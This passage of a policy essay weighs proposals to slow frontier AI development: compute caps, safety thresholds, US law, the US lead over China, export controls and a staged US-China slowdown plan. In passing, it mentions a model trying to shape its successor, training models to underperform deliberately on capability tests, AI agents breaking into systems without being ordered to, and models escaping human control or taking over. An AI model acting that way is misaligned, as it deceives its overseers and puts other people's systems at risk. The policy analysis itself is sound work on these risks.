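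Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the rapid growth in capability that they expect from recursive self-improvement, by a year. That is several times the delay Lifland expects from the waiting period, though the two estimates use different milestones. Larsen and Dean still think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable arrangement.

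A company could get around a cap by hiding jobs or misclassifying them. It could also pay an outside firm to generate training data, or train on records of its customers' use, so that compute counted as serving customers would really be improving its models. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices and have auditors check. On the website for the cap, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that basic logging is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all compute, a company capped at 15% could be using 21%.

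Extra safety compute may not need to come out of capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that can take compute from either capabilities research or customers. In this model, moving compute from customers to safety early cuts a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%, without delaying any new capability. The best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point.

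This suggests that a minimum for safety research might provide much of the benefit. But Gan's regulator also has to respect a deadline for every new capability and a limit on what customers lose, which restricts how much slowing down could achieve. The results also depend on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody knows.

The AI Futures Project claimed that the US government could require pacing today with little further preparation. A reader replied that no existing statute mentions compute shares, training runs or capability caps. The president could try to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the Supreme Court has ruled that it does not authorise peacetime tariffs, and limiting AI research would be just as novel a use of it. Another candidate is the Defense Production Act, but its purpose is to increase factory output, and using it to restrict data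 centres would reverse that purpose. The reader estimated that passing a new law and writing the rules under it would take four to six years.

The objection to relying on existing powers looks strong, and the group concedes that some of its measures may need Congress. Officials forced OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, but such pressure lasts only as long as officials want it to. The estimate of four to six years is less convincing. Other readers pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Much of the estimated time also goes on setting up an agency and writing detailed rules. A statute that set its own numbers, such as a 90-day wait or a 15% cap, could apply sooner than one that left the thresholds to an agency, although somebody would still have to check compliance.

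### Conditional limits, and a ban

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is more worried about slowing AI down unnecessarily. It finds good evidence that companies are automating AI research, but much weaker evidence on how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. It cites a simple METR forecast that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but notes that, as of August, the research group Epoch AI had seen no recent acceleration in its capability measurements.

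IFP therefore proposes an if-then scheme. Analysts would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company passed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move researchers and compute from that work to spreading existing AI more widely, or to research that made further automation safer. The safety research could improve the models themselves or society's defences against them.

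Under this scheme, AI might still improve much faster than it does today. IFP mainly wants to prevent weekly or daily jumps as large as the one in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos. It also hopes concrete thresholds will let people who disagree about the future agree on a rule now, since those who expect no explosion in capability would expect the limits never to apply.

IFP has not set any thresholds, and its plan limits nothing until someone does. Most of its 23 recommendations concern preparation, such as developing verification technology and requiring companies to report on automated research. This focus makes the plan easier to pass, but the plan assumes that the government will notice when a threshold is crossed and still have time to respond.

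Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar start from the opposite presumption. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place. Sanders argued for stopping development rather than merely slowing it.

The four designs compare as follows:

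| Proposal | What it limits | What triggers the limit | Who decides | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Use of new models in AI research; training and deployment of models whose safety lags | A significantly more capable model, or a crossed threshold | A qualified agency | Improve models in small steps; call research safety work |
| AI Futures Project | Compute for capabilities R&D, the age of the models used in it, or total risk | The law taking effect | The government sets the limits; auditors check them | Hide or misclassify jobs; train on customers' data |
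| IFP | Automated research likely to cause severe harm | A threshold set in advance | Unsettled; CAISI would draft guidelines | Keep measured results just under the threshold |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence, and for now all advanced development | The law taking effect | Congress, since the pause lasts until federal regulation is in place | Dispute what counts as superintelligent or advanced |

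### Compute caps or safety-based thresholds?

Amodei prefers thresholds to compute caps, and he has warned that limits on inputs such as compute may be "gameable". A cap also applies equally to careful and careless companies. A company that catches its model trying to shape its successor should withdraw the model and fix the problem, but a cap gives it no particular reason to do so. The AI Futures Project made much the same case in its August proposal, describing a well-run risk ceiling as probably the ideal regime. A risk ceiling would reward companies for using safer but more expensive designs. It would also slow development most in the later, more dangerous stages, whereas most of the delay from a constant compute share comes early, when models are less capable.

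By November, a researcher at the same group was arguing against using such a system now. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that even a company that knows exactly where the danger begins should not wait until the last moment to slow down, because its means of stopping may be weaker than it thinks. It adds that a company that stops just short of a dangerous model may have its training recipe stolen, and that a promise to stop later persuades rivals less than stopping now.

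Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on ad hoc judgement while companies pressed them for approval, and dangerous work might continue "with a stamp of approval".

OpenAI's release of Astra, which its testers could not vouch for, supports his view. Under a law based on safety, the outcome in a case like that would depend on who has to prove what. If a company must prove that its model is safe and nobody knows how, the law becomes a ban, but it may hardly ever slow anyone down if the government must prove that the model is dangerous. Amodei would let the government block models that present an unacceptable risk, which seems to put the burden of proof on the government.

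Such judgements also give officials a great deal of power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, called the regulator the plan's single point of failure. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei does ask for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can currently avoid contested judgement calls, but prefers them to letting each company weigh the public's risk against its own profit.

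A compute cap sets the same percentage for every company, so an official can't easily use it to favour or punish one of them. A bribed official could still ignore a breach, but the AI Futures Project argues that outsiders would catch this more easily than a biased risk assessment.

Caps and safety-based rules can also work in sequence. Westover would restrict AI research now, either by limiting compute or by keeping new models out of the research for six months, while researchers develop a science of risk assessment. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, posted on LessWrong, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as long waiting periods, or slightly better. Politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows progress immediately and a wait has more effect later. Starting with a cap seems the stronger position for the next few years,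 because an auditor can already count chip-hours, with some error, whereas a safety threshold requires a measurement that does not yet exist.

OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence, which still has no numerical value, faces a similar difficulty because it needs a measure of capability that companies can't easily manipulate. The perplexity figures OpenAI now publishes would not be enough, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. The AI Futures Project suggests a broad index of test results, including some private tests. A company might still train its models to deliberately do badly on these tests, so auditors would also need to examine the training.

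### Passing a law and keeping it

At the start of December 2026, no federal law limited the pace of AI development. Of the four proposals, only the Sanders-Casar ban was a bill before Congress.

The November elections made a US pacing law more likely. In 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin reports that Democrats will hold at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. A contested bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and he thinks an AI bill could probably get them because several Republican senators also want to act. In polls he cites, 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin doesn't think a strong pacing law would get that many votes without another shock at least as great as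 the attack on Hugging Face.

In the meantime, Congress could pass measures that both parties already support, such as requiring companies to secure their model weights before they train more powerful models. It could also fund CAISI through bills that are hard for a president to veto, such as the annual defence bill, and question company staff under oath. Wiblin wants people to draft stronger legislation now, so that a good bill is ready if a disaster suddenly makes it possible to pass one.

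Once in force, a pacing law would be hard to repeal, because repeal would need the same votes in Congress and the president's signature. A hostile administration could more easily weaken it by appointing a regulator who set the thresholds too high to matter, or by letting the agency run short of staff. IFP wants CAISI to receive at least $84 million a year. A threshold written into the statute would be harder to relax quietly than one left to an agency, but also harder to correct if it proved wrong.

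Companies would have strong reasons to lobby against any limit. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* reports that Anthropic cannot cancel about 80% of its computing commitments, so it has to earn money from that compute. The AI Futures Project's compute shares would let it keep selling access to existing models, so its investors would have less to gain from repeal than under a complete halt. The Sanders-Casar pause would give companies a reason to want Congress to finish federal regulation, because the pause would last until that regulation was in place. Under every other proposal, companies gain from delay.

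State laws could provide a fallback. California's SB 53 already requires companies to submit quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, and Wiblin wants the state to go much further until Congress acts. If a federal law set only a minimum, as Amodei proposes, California could keep stricter rules even if the federal government neglected its own. The industry's October draft would remove some of that protection by overriding certain state laws, which would leave more of the regulation to whoever held power in Washington.

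## A slowdown by the United States without China

A US law could slow OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it would not bind Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Amodei therefore thinks the size of the American companies' lead limits how far they can slow down. If they slow by more than that lead, he writes in his September essay, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI development and regulation at the Centre for the Governance of AI, quotes this passage.

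This limit applies to the total progress the United States gives up, so a gentle slowdown can last much longer than the lead. If American companies are seven months ahead, they can give up seven months of progress before China draws level. That takes seven months if they stop completely, fourteen months at half speed, and nearly three years at 80% of full speed.

The calculation also assumes that China's speed stays the same whatever the United States does. If each month of American delay also delayed China by half a month, a seven-month lead would cover fourteen months of American delay. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two. For today's lead to cover a one-year American delay, China's delay would have to be about 40% as long. For a two-year delay, it would have to be about 70% as long.

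### How large the lead is

Most estimates put China's best AI models six or seven months behind American ones. Across dozens of AI tests, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months ago, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Epoch AI, which dates each model by its public release, finds an average gap of about seven months.

Release dates don't account for models that a company has finished but not released. Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best models for months, while Chinese developers seem to rush theirs out. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, therefore adds two months, its author's personal estimate, to Epoch's figure.

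Mozilla's shorter estimate of three to six months compares the best open-weight models with the frontier. Many of those models are Chinese, but Mozilla was not comparing countries. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* says the gap could now grow to nine months. It also reports that the leading American model scores 65 and the leading Chinese model 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. That is a large difference, but index points do not convert directly into months.

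Comparing computing power suggests a bigger lead. IFP estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what they rent abroad. IFP thinks this advantage alone should put the United States about 13 months ahead, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. In 2025 Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. Chinese models are closer than either figure implies, so Chinese developers must be making up the difference in some other way.

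### What China gains by following

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader, meets less wind and keeps up with much less effort. They can follow American work through several channels:

- They can train their own models on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation.
- They can adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and so get more from the same compute.
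- They can wait a few months and buy the specialised datasets and practice tasks that American companies used, at a much lower price.
- Spies can steal secrets or model weights.
- Researchers can read blog posts about promising techniques, or hear about them at parties in San Francisco.

IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. The estimate relies on scarce evidence, such as experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. ChinaTalk suspects that all the channels together recover slightly more, and concludes that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind without them. Neither this figure nor the present gap of six to seven months includes the extra two months for unreleased models.

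Chinese developers almost certainly try to learn from American models. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation campaigns, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Anthropic attributed them to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and other Chinese companies. The largest campaign that ChinaTalk describes, with 151 million exchanges, concentrated on software engineering and other long tasks. Coding ability matters especially here because most AI research is software work, so a model that codes well can help build its successor.

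It is harder to establish how much this copying has helped the Chinese companies. Moonshot says that its Kimi K3 model improved through changes to its architecture, and denies that distillation was responsible. Chinese developers have also found ways to save compute. ChinaTalk doubts that these savings explain the small gap, since American companies can run more experiments and also benefit from Chinese discoveries.

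### Limits on compute and delays to releases

ChinaTalk considers two ways for the United States to slow down alone. The first restricts companies' inputs to AI research, for instance by capping the compute they use or how much of the work they automate. The second lets companies develop at full speed but requires them to wait longer before releasing each new model. Only the first is pacing under the definitions used here.

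A cap on compute shortens the American lead by less than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last. By a rough calculation from IFP's figures, if 16 times the compute (four doublings) is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Halving the compute that American companies use for capabilities would therefore shorten their lead by about 3.25 months.

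How much of the lead remains depends on how much China still gains by following the United States. The table shows two possibilities. In the first, following always gains China 6.5 months. In the second, it always closes half of the gap, so any American delay also delays China by half as much. The third row uses Larsen and Dean's example of pacing.

| Compute for American capabilities research | Lead from compute alone | Lead left if following is worth 6.5 months | Lead left if following recovers half the gap |
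|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Halved | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| Cut from 64% to 19% | 7.3 months | 0.8 months | 3.7 months |
| Cut to a quarter | 6.5 months | None | 3.3 months |

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on inputs would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. The calculation supports this for a moderate cut. For a severe cut, the answer depends on whether the American delay carries over. A lead of 0.8 months would also be too small to detect, because estimates of today's lead differ by several months.

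The calculation's weakest assumption is that lost compute sets a company back only once. Developers use compute to search for better training methods as well as to train models, so each month under a cap would probably put a company further behind where it would otherwise have been. Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap to delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year, whereas the calculation gives a loss of about seven months. A one-year delay would use up a 6.5-month lead unless it also delayed China by nearly half as long.

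The value of a doubling is uncertain too. Astral Codex Ten estimated that ten times the compute is worth one to two years, and used this to argue that the delay from safety rules would be too short to lose the race. But if that estimate is right, each doubling is worth 3.6 to 7.2 months, and at the upper end, halving American compute would erase today's lead.

Delaying releases works differently. Suppose American companies hold every model for an extra six months but continue development at full speed. At one extreme, Chinese developers fall back by the full six months because they have only older models to learn from. This puts them 12.5 months behind the best model inside an American company, although the gap between public models is still 6.5 months. At the other extreme, the delay does not affect Chinese developers. The true American lead is still 6.5 months, but the public gap shrinks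 to half a month, so China seems to have almost caught up.

Releasing models later should not shrink the true American lead and might widen it. ChinaTalk suggests combining later releases with limits on compute, in the hope that slowing Chinese developers would offset some of the progress the United States gives up. American companies would lose some sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of that revenue would go to Chinese rivals.

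That hope depends on Chinese developers learning mainly from models that the public can use. Spies can still steal an unreleased model, and it may be more worth stealing than a released one. News of a good training method can also spread without any release.

American companies may already have blocked some distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers can harvest by 90 to 99%. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If these safeguards hold, the American lead should grow even without a slowdown, and delaying releases would do little more to hold China back because distillation would already be limited.

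Safeguards meant to keep Chinese companies from training on Claude's outputs may not hold. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. In China, resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. When Claude writes software, its edits and test runs are visible even if its reasoning is hidden. A Chinese company can train on those actions and check the resulting code by running it.

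Chinese developers also gain less from following American ones as the gap closes. In the table's more favourable case, the American lead runs out after the United States has given up 13 months of progress. Chinese developers would then have nothing left to copy, and further American delay would no longer slow them down.

### Is any lead long enough?

If making advanced AI safe takes many years, all of these leads are much too short. Larsen and Dean doubt that a year would be enough, and the Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on superintelligence has no time limit. Even with a 24-month lead, and with half of every American delay carrying over to China, the United States could slow down for only four years before losing its lead. For people who think safety will take many years, ChinaTalk's analysis is a reason for the United States to start slowing before China agrees, but China would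 still have to join later. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is meant to bring China in through a slowdown that the two countries agree to in stages.

A country could also decide to slow down by more than its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader gains by slowing down if the danger is great enough, even when its rival keeps racing. Amodei's limit assumes that falling behind China would be worse than continuing to race, and people who expect the winner to lose control of its own AI may disagree.

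Qian expects the United States to feel that its lead over China is too small, however large it gets. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls would make Americans more comfortable with pacing. She asked how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", which also does not specify how large it must be before slowing down is acceptable.

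In her view, people judge the race partly by Chinese advantages that matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its AI developers are short of advanced chips and memory, which extra power cannot replace. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still doing so in 2025, although commentators point to prominent researchers who have returned to China. China's advantage in data is also doubtful, because developers in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

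Each new Chinese model can revive the fear that China will catch up. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* described surprise in Washington and Silicon Valley at how small the gap seemed. Sacks has said that "every month counts" because the United States is only six to nine months ahead, but the same argument could apply to a lead of fourteen or twenty months.

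Qian has a good explanation for why the present American lead has reassured so few people. Their anxiety may sometimes be justified, since public tests cannot rule out hidden progress. But a pacing law could set in advance how large a lead is enough, for example by specifying the measured lead below which American limits would loosen. Congress would have to agree on a measure, and Epoch's and Mozilla's estimates already differ by as much as four months.

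### Export controls as a way to buy time

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei wants to lengthen the United States' short lead over China. He wants the United States and its allies to restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop smuggling, block remote access to data centres, and protect model weights from theft.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter controls and less distillation could secure the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that safety talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead. It cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would also gain commercially from such controls.

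In November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting. Chinese companies had been using advanced Nvidia chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia, which let them train on the chips without importing them. Under the new rule, which took effect on 19 November, operators need a licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of such computing power. Some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ("SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

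Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an IFP estimate that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips provide another fifth. If each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, China's loss of remote access would add a little over a month to the American lead. Losing the smuggled chips as well would bring the total to nearly three months, less than the United States would give up by halving its own capabilities compute. The effect would grow if American supply kept expanding while China's did not.

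The effects vary widely around these averages from company to company. Moonshot relies heavily on overseas data centres, and a person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the usual six months between major releases could become a year or more without them. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. Another anonymous source said safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for its delay, and that the new rule could delay it into 2027. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have probably stockpiled enough Nvidia chips to reduce the rule's effect on them.

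The two kinds of pressure also affect different stages of training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told VOA that safeguards against distillation mainly slow updates to existing models, because developers use the copied outputs after pretraining. Limits on remote computing do more harm to the large pretraining runs for flagship models. If a slowdown depended on both, Chinese updates could therefore falter within months, while the full effect on new flagship models could take longer to appear.

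Chinese companies are already adapting. Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on a smaller existing model and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times as large. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe, and middlemen may be able to lease more in Japan or Kazakhstan. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use Huawei's chips. Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

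### How controls affect the chance of an agreement

Buying time this way can make it harder to get China's agreement. The Commerce Department issued its rule three days before Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Despite the rule, the presidents met on friendly terms and talked about AI.

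In the longer term, export controls give China more reason to build its own chips. Trump said in November that if America did not sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". China has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip that Washington allows it to buy, to push companies toward domestic chips. If that effort succeeds, the United States will have less to withhold in a negotiation and may find it harder to know how much compute China has.

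Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for verifiable limits on Chinese AI development. But relaxing them would shorten the lead that makes an American slowdown possible. China also has little reason to accept limits that would leave it permanently behind.

It is unclear whether a larger American lead would make China more willing to talk. Anthropic thinks it would. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates talks. That fits Anthropic's view, since a country that expected to stay far behind might prefer a deal. But such a country might also decide that it had to catch up before it could negotiate safely.

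Export controls are part of Amodei's wider plan for a coalition of democracies. According to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), the members would coordinate their regulation, share advanced chips with one another and keep them from adversaries. A coalition could stop developers from escaping one member's rules by moving to another. It would also require agreement among far fewer governments than a global body would.

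Ryan objects that a biological weapon designed with AI, or a model that escaped human control, would threaten people outside the coalition just as much. Members could not inspect work in countries they had excluded, and those countries would have little reason to obey rules they did not help write. He adds that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only once, as recipients of benefits, although many have weak health systems and poor defences against hacking. He wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification and to give the most exposed countries a central part in setting standards.

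These objections are strong against a coalition that never admits anyone else, but Amodei treats universal participation as a longer-term aim. In September he also said that any agreement with a rival government should either have strong verification or be so limited that a cheater could not gain an overwhelming military advantage. By that standard, a ban on AI help with biological weapons is a much easier place to start than a limit on the overall pace of AI development.

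### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments are starting with something more limited than either. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which the White House calls the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November. China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

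The channel's purpose is to keep a serious incident from escalating. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House announcement gave no start date and did not specify which incidents would justify an alert or what information each side would share. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by 17 November neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The two sides have therefore agreed to create a channel without a published duty to report anything in particular or any way to check whether the other has withheld information.

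Whether the exchange due by November took place depends on whether talks between the two leaders count. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November, but there seem to be no public reports of a separate session at which officials compared tests.

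At the meeting, Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The same day, Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump has consistently refused to slow American development, arguing that the country must keep its lead over China.

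A day later, Trump seemed to shift his position slightly. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he told journalists he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super". He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when the governments would negotiate them. A shared restriction would be new for an administration that has treated such rules as a way to lose to China, but so far there are no terms for either side to follow.

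Bessent said the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is the only November result that would restrict either government. It covers military use but not the pace of development, and Bessent mentioned no way to verify it. He also said it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

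China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and the British prime minister has called for a global pact on AI, but neither proposal obliged any country to slow down or let others inspect its work.

McGuire thinks the limited results of September may be close to the most the relationship can bear. Even the incident channel would first require each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, Triolo told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and they would need technical staff to run the channel. He suggests one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. OpenAI's agents showed in July that such a break-in can happen without anyone ordering it.

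## Plan A: a slowdown agreed in stages by the United States and China

The incident channel would help Washington and Beijing manage an AI emergency, but it would not slow AI development in either country. The most detailed proposal for slowing both is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the two governments strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, according to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's post announcing the plan. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group does not think people can put off superintelligence forever, but thinks they can slow it down enough for the world to get ready.

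### Pause first, then negotiate

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take a far longer slowdown than the American lead allows, so he recommends this order of action:

1. The United States pauses AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious.
2. It then tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. This could be Plan A or a much longer halt, which the group calls Plan S.
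3. If the talks fail, and the Chinese government seems determined to race whatever happens, the United States resumes development. It goes as slowly as it can without losing to China, and works to slow China down as well. This is Plan B.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the group, also wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise his case in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

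A pause at home is a more convincing signal than a speech, because the United States gives up part of its lead by pausing. But Plan B depends on that same lead. If the talks last a year and then collapse, the United States may have little of the lead it would need to go slowly. Washington would therefore have to decide beforehand how much of its lead to give up for talks, and China could gain by prolonging them.

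### Four phases from 2029 to 2040

Plan A starts with a crude, hurried deal. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country publicly declares its compute, the whole world temporarily stops new training runs, and a long negotiation over the later rules begins. Inspectors would probably enforce the stop by checking that data centres run only finished models.

In this first phase, the United States gives up some of its lead, and both countries stop keeping the locations of their chips secret. They take joint control of new chips and try to locate existing ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the plan, estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips.

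Either side might leave at this point if it suspected the other of hiding many more. The suspicion would have some basis. Analysts count AI compute in units of one Nvidia H100 chip, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. In a side branch of Plan A about a secret Chinese project, the project has only about 500,000, which is a very small part of the roughly 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario at the start of 2029.

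Training resumes in the second phase, under what Plan A calls total research transparency. Frontier companies publish their algorithms but not their weights, and the two countries audit each other's data centres. The United States gives up more than China, because unpublished methods help keep its companies ahead. Plan A aims for most progress in these years to come from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because a secret project could copy a published algorithm but not a data centre.

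Both countries also accept limits on growth. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary that quotes the terms, reports that production of robots and compute may grow at most fourfold a year. AI-enabled industry must stay inside special economic zones, which are monitored much like the data centres, and companies need permits for new robots and compute. In 2032 the American limit is 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots. According to the commentary, these limits will probably be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

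A country might leave in these years because it thought the limits favoured its rival, or because it had built up enough compute to win a race. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal broke down, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than a race without the deal. How much this matters depends on how dangerous it would be to race now. If racing now would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster race later is little worse. But if the risk today is 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the compute built up during the deal could create a danger that did not exist before.

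The plan proposes to deter violations through "mutually assured compute destruction", in which both sides prepare in advance so that a country breaking the deal can expect to lose its own compute. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, defends continued growth provided this deterrent is in place. It rates a breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more neglected risk than a secret project.

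The third phase is the pause itself. In 2035, when models match the top human experts, both countries stop making them more capable. Training runs may take place only in audited clusters, and inspectors keep counting chips. Both sides give up further capability and any military advantage it would bring, but they keep the models they have. Those models are worth a great deal, since only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s in the scenario. The pause lasts until 2040 in the main story but could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, according to Rodriguez and Cox. A government could lose patience long before then. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* notes that the plan itself lists a leader deciding to scale ahead of the others as one way it could fail.

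In the fourth phase, from 2040, development restarts and leads to superintelligence. Each side gives up the chance to go first, and transparent research lets each see what the other is doing. A country would be most tempted to leave the agreement just before the restart, when it would have five years of unused compute.

### How long a leader can wait alone

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long a country can stay ahead if it pauses alone, as the United States would in the plan's first step. The model has a leading country and a follower. It starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes the leader 18 months.

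The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by learning from the leader, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap, G, each month. Its total speed is a + δG. If the leader stops, the follower gains quickly at first and then slows, because less and less remains to copy. It draws level after

T = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG₀/a.

Here G₀ is the gap when the leader stops, and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research at that moment. If copying supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress, u is 4, and the follower takes about twice the length of the lead to catch up. A six-month lead then allows a pause of about 12 months.

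Gan took these 12 months from the AI Futures Project rather than measuring them. He took the six-month lead from the same source and calculated that, for both figures to be true, copying must supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. The 12 months are close to the 13 that IFP's figures gave when every American delay also delayed China by half as much.

The follower never overtakes the leader if the leader advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's example, keeping that pace takes only about 0.86% of the leader's compute. If the leader spends 0.5% of its compute on capabilities and 25% on safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

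The 0.86% figure is probably too low for the United States and China. Gan's follower does as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, but IFP estimates that Chinese developers have about a sixteenth of American compute, or 6%. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a sixteenth of the compute gives a quarter of the speed. The leader would then need to keep about 3% of its compute on capabilities to stay ahead. A leader that kept only this minimum would end up barely in front and have almost no time to react to a surprise.

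### Which ways of slowing work against a racing rival?

Gan also compares several domestic rules while the follower races. They resemble the options that the AI Futures Project proposed for US law, and the results differ sharply:

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if both countries run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
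| Pauses for 12 months and uses the time for safety research | 29% | 94% |
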